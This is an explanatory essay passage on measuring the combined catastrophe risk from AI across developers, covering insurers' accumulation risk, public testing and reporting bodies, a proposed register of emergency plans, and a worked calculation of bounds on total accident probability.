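*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem. Companies measure risk in different ways, and the paper's open questions include how to define it so that results are comparable between companies and sensitive to this build-up, and how to combine different kinds of harm from a single model. Developers' policies mostly judge each risk separately, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A full total would have to combine all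 kinds of harm and then add up the results across developers, and there is no settled method for either step. The paper assigns these questions to developers, researchers, standards bodies and others but deliberately proposes no solutions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers the whole industry, including the safeguards that several developers added as a precaution in 2025. It reviews existing evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider social effects, but doesn't give a probability for the combined risk from all developers. It also relies heavily on what companies and researchers choose to publish.

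Insurers have a financial reason to add up risks across companies, because one event can cause claims on many policies. They call this danger *accumulation risk*. If an insurer has 1,000 policies worth $10 million each and 40% of the customers depend on the same AI provider, one failure there could cost it $4 billion. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track this exposure, share data on incidents and commission models of AI catastrophes, including failures that spread between many agents.

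Most of that work still has to be done. Trout and colleagues report that most of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning it falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. Past claims are also a weak guide to future losses because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

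Even a good insurance model would measure only the insured part of the total, up to the policy limits, so it would capture little of the harm from a pandemic and none of the harm from human extinction. It may also miss losses caused by the reaction to a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers suddenly withdrew their cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

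Public testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI are better placed to compare developers, because they can run the same tests on several companies' models. The results help show whether attackers could switch from one model to another, but not how people use the models or how often anyone will attempt an attack. These bodies also can't test a model that a company keeps to itself.

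Other public bodies receive documents instead of running tests. The European Union's AI Office gets safety reports from companies that follow the Code of Practice. California's emergency services office receives large developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and from 2027 it must publish combined, anonymous information about serious incidents each year. This will be one of the few official figures to cover several developers at once, but it will count incidents that companies notice and report, so it could rise simply because companies get better at noticing them.

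Mengesha proposes a public register of emergency plans. A public authority would write the scenarios and collect comparable plans from developers, cloud companies and government agencies. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts. The authority could discover, for instance, that four developers all plan to relax their safeguards if a fifth does, which nobody could see from one policy alone. The register would show whether one company's decision could set off several others, though it wouldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

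A public body with confidential estimates from every developer could already calculate a rough range for the total risk of an accident. If five developers each report 0.2%, the total is between 0.2%, if they always fail together, and 1%, if no two ever do. (This leaves out accidents that happen only because several companies' systems interact.) The body could therefore get within a factor of five without knowing how far the developers' faults overlap. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the range grows to between 0.02% and 10%. Better estimates for each developer would narrow the range much more than better knowledge of how their failures are linked.
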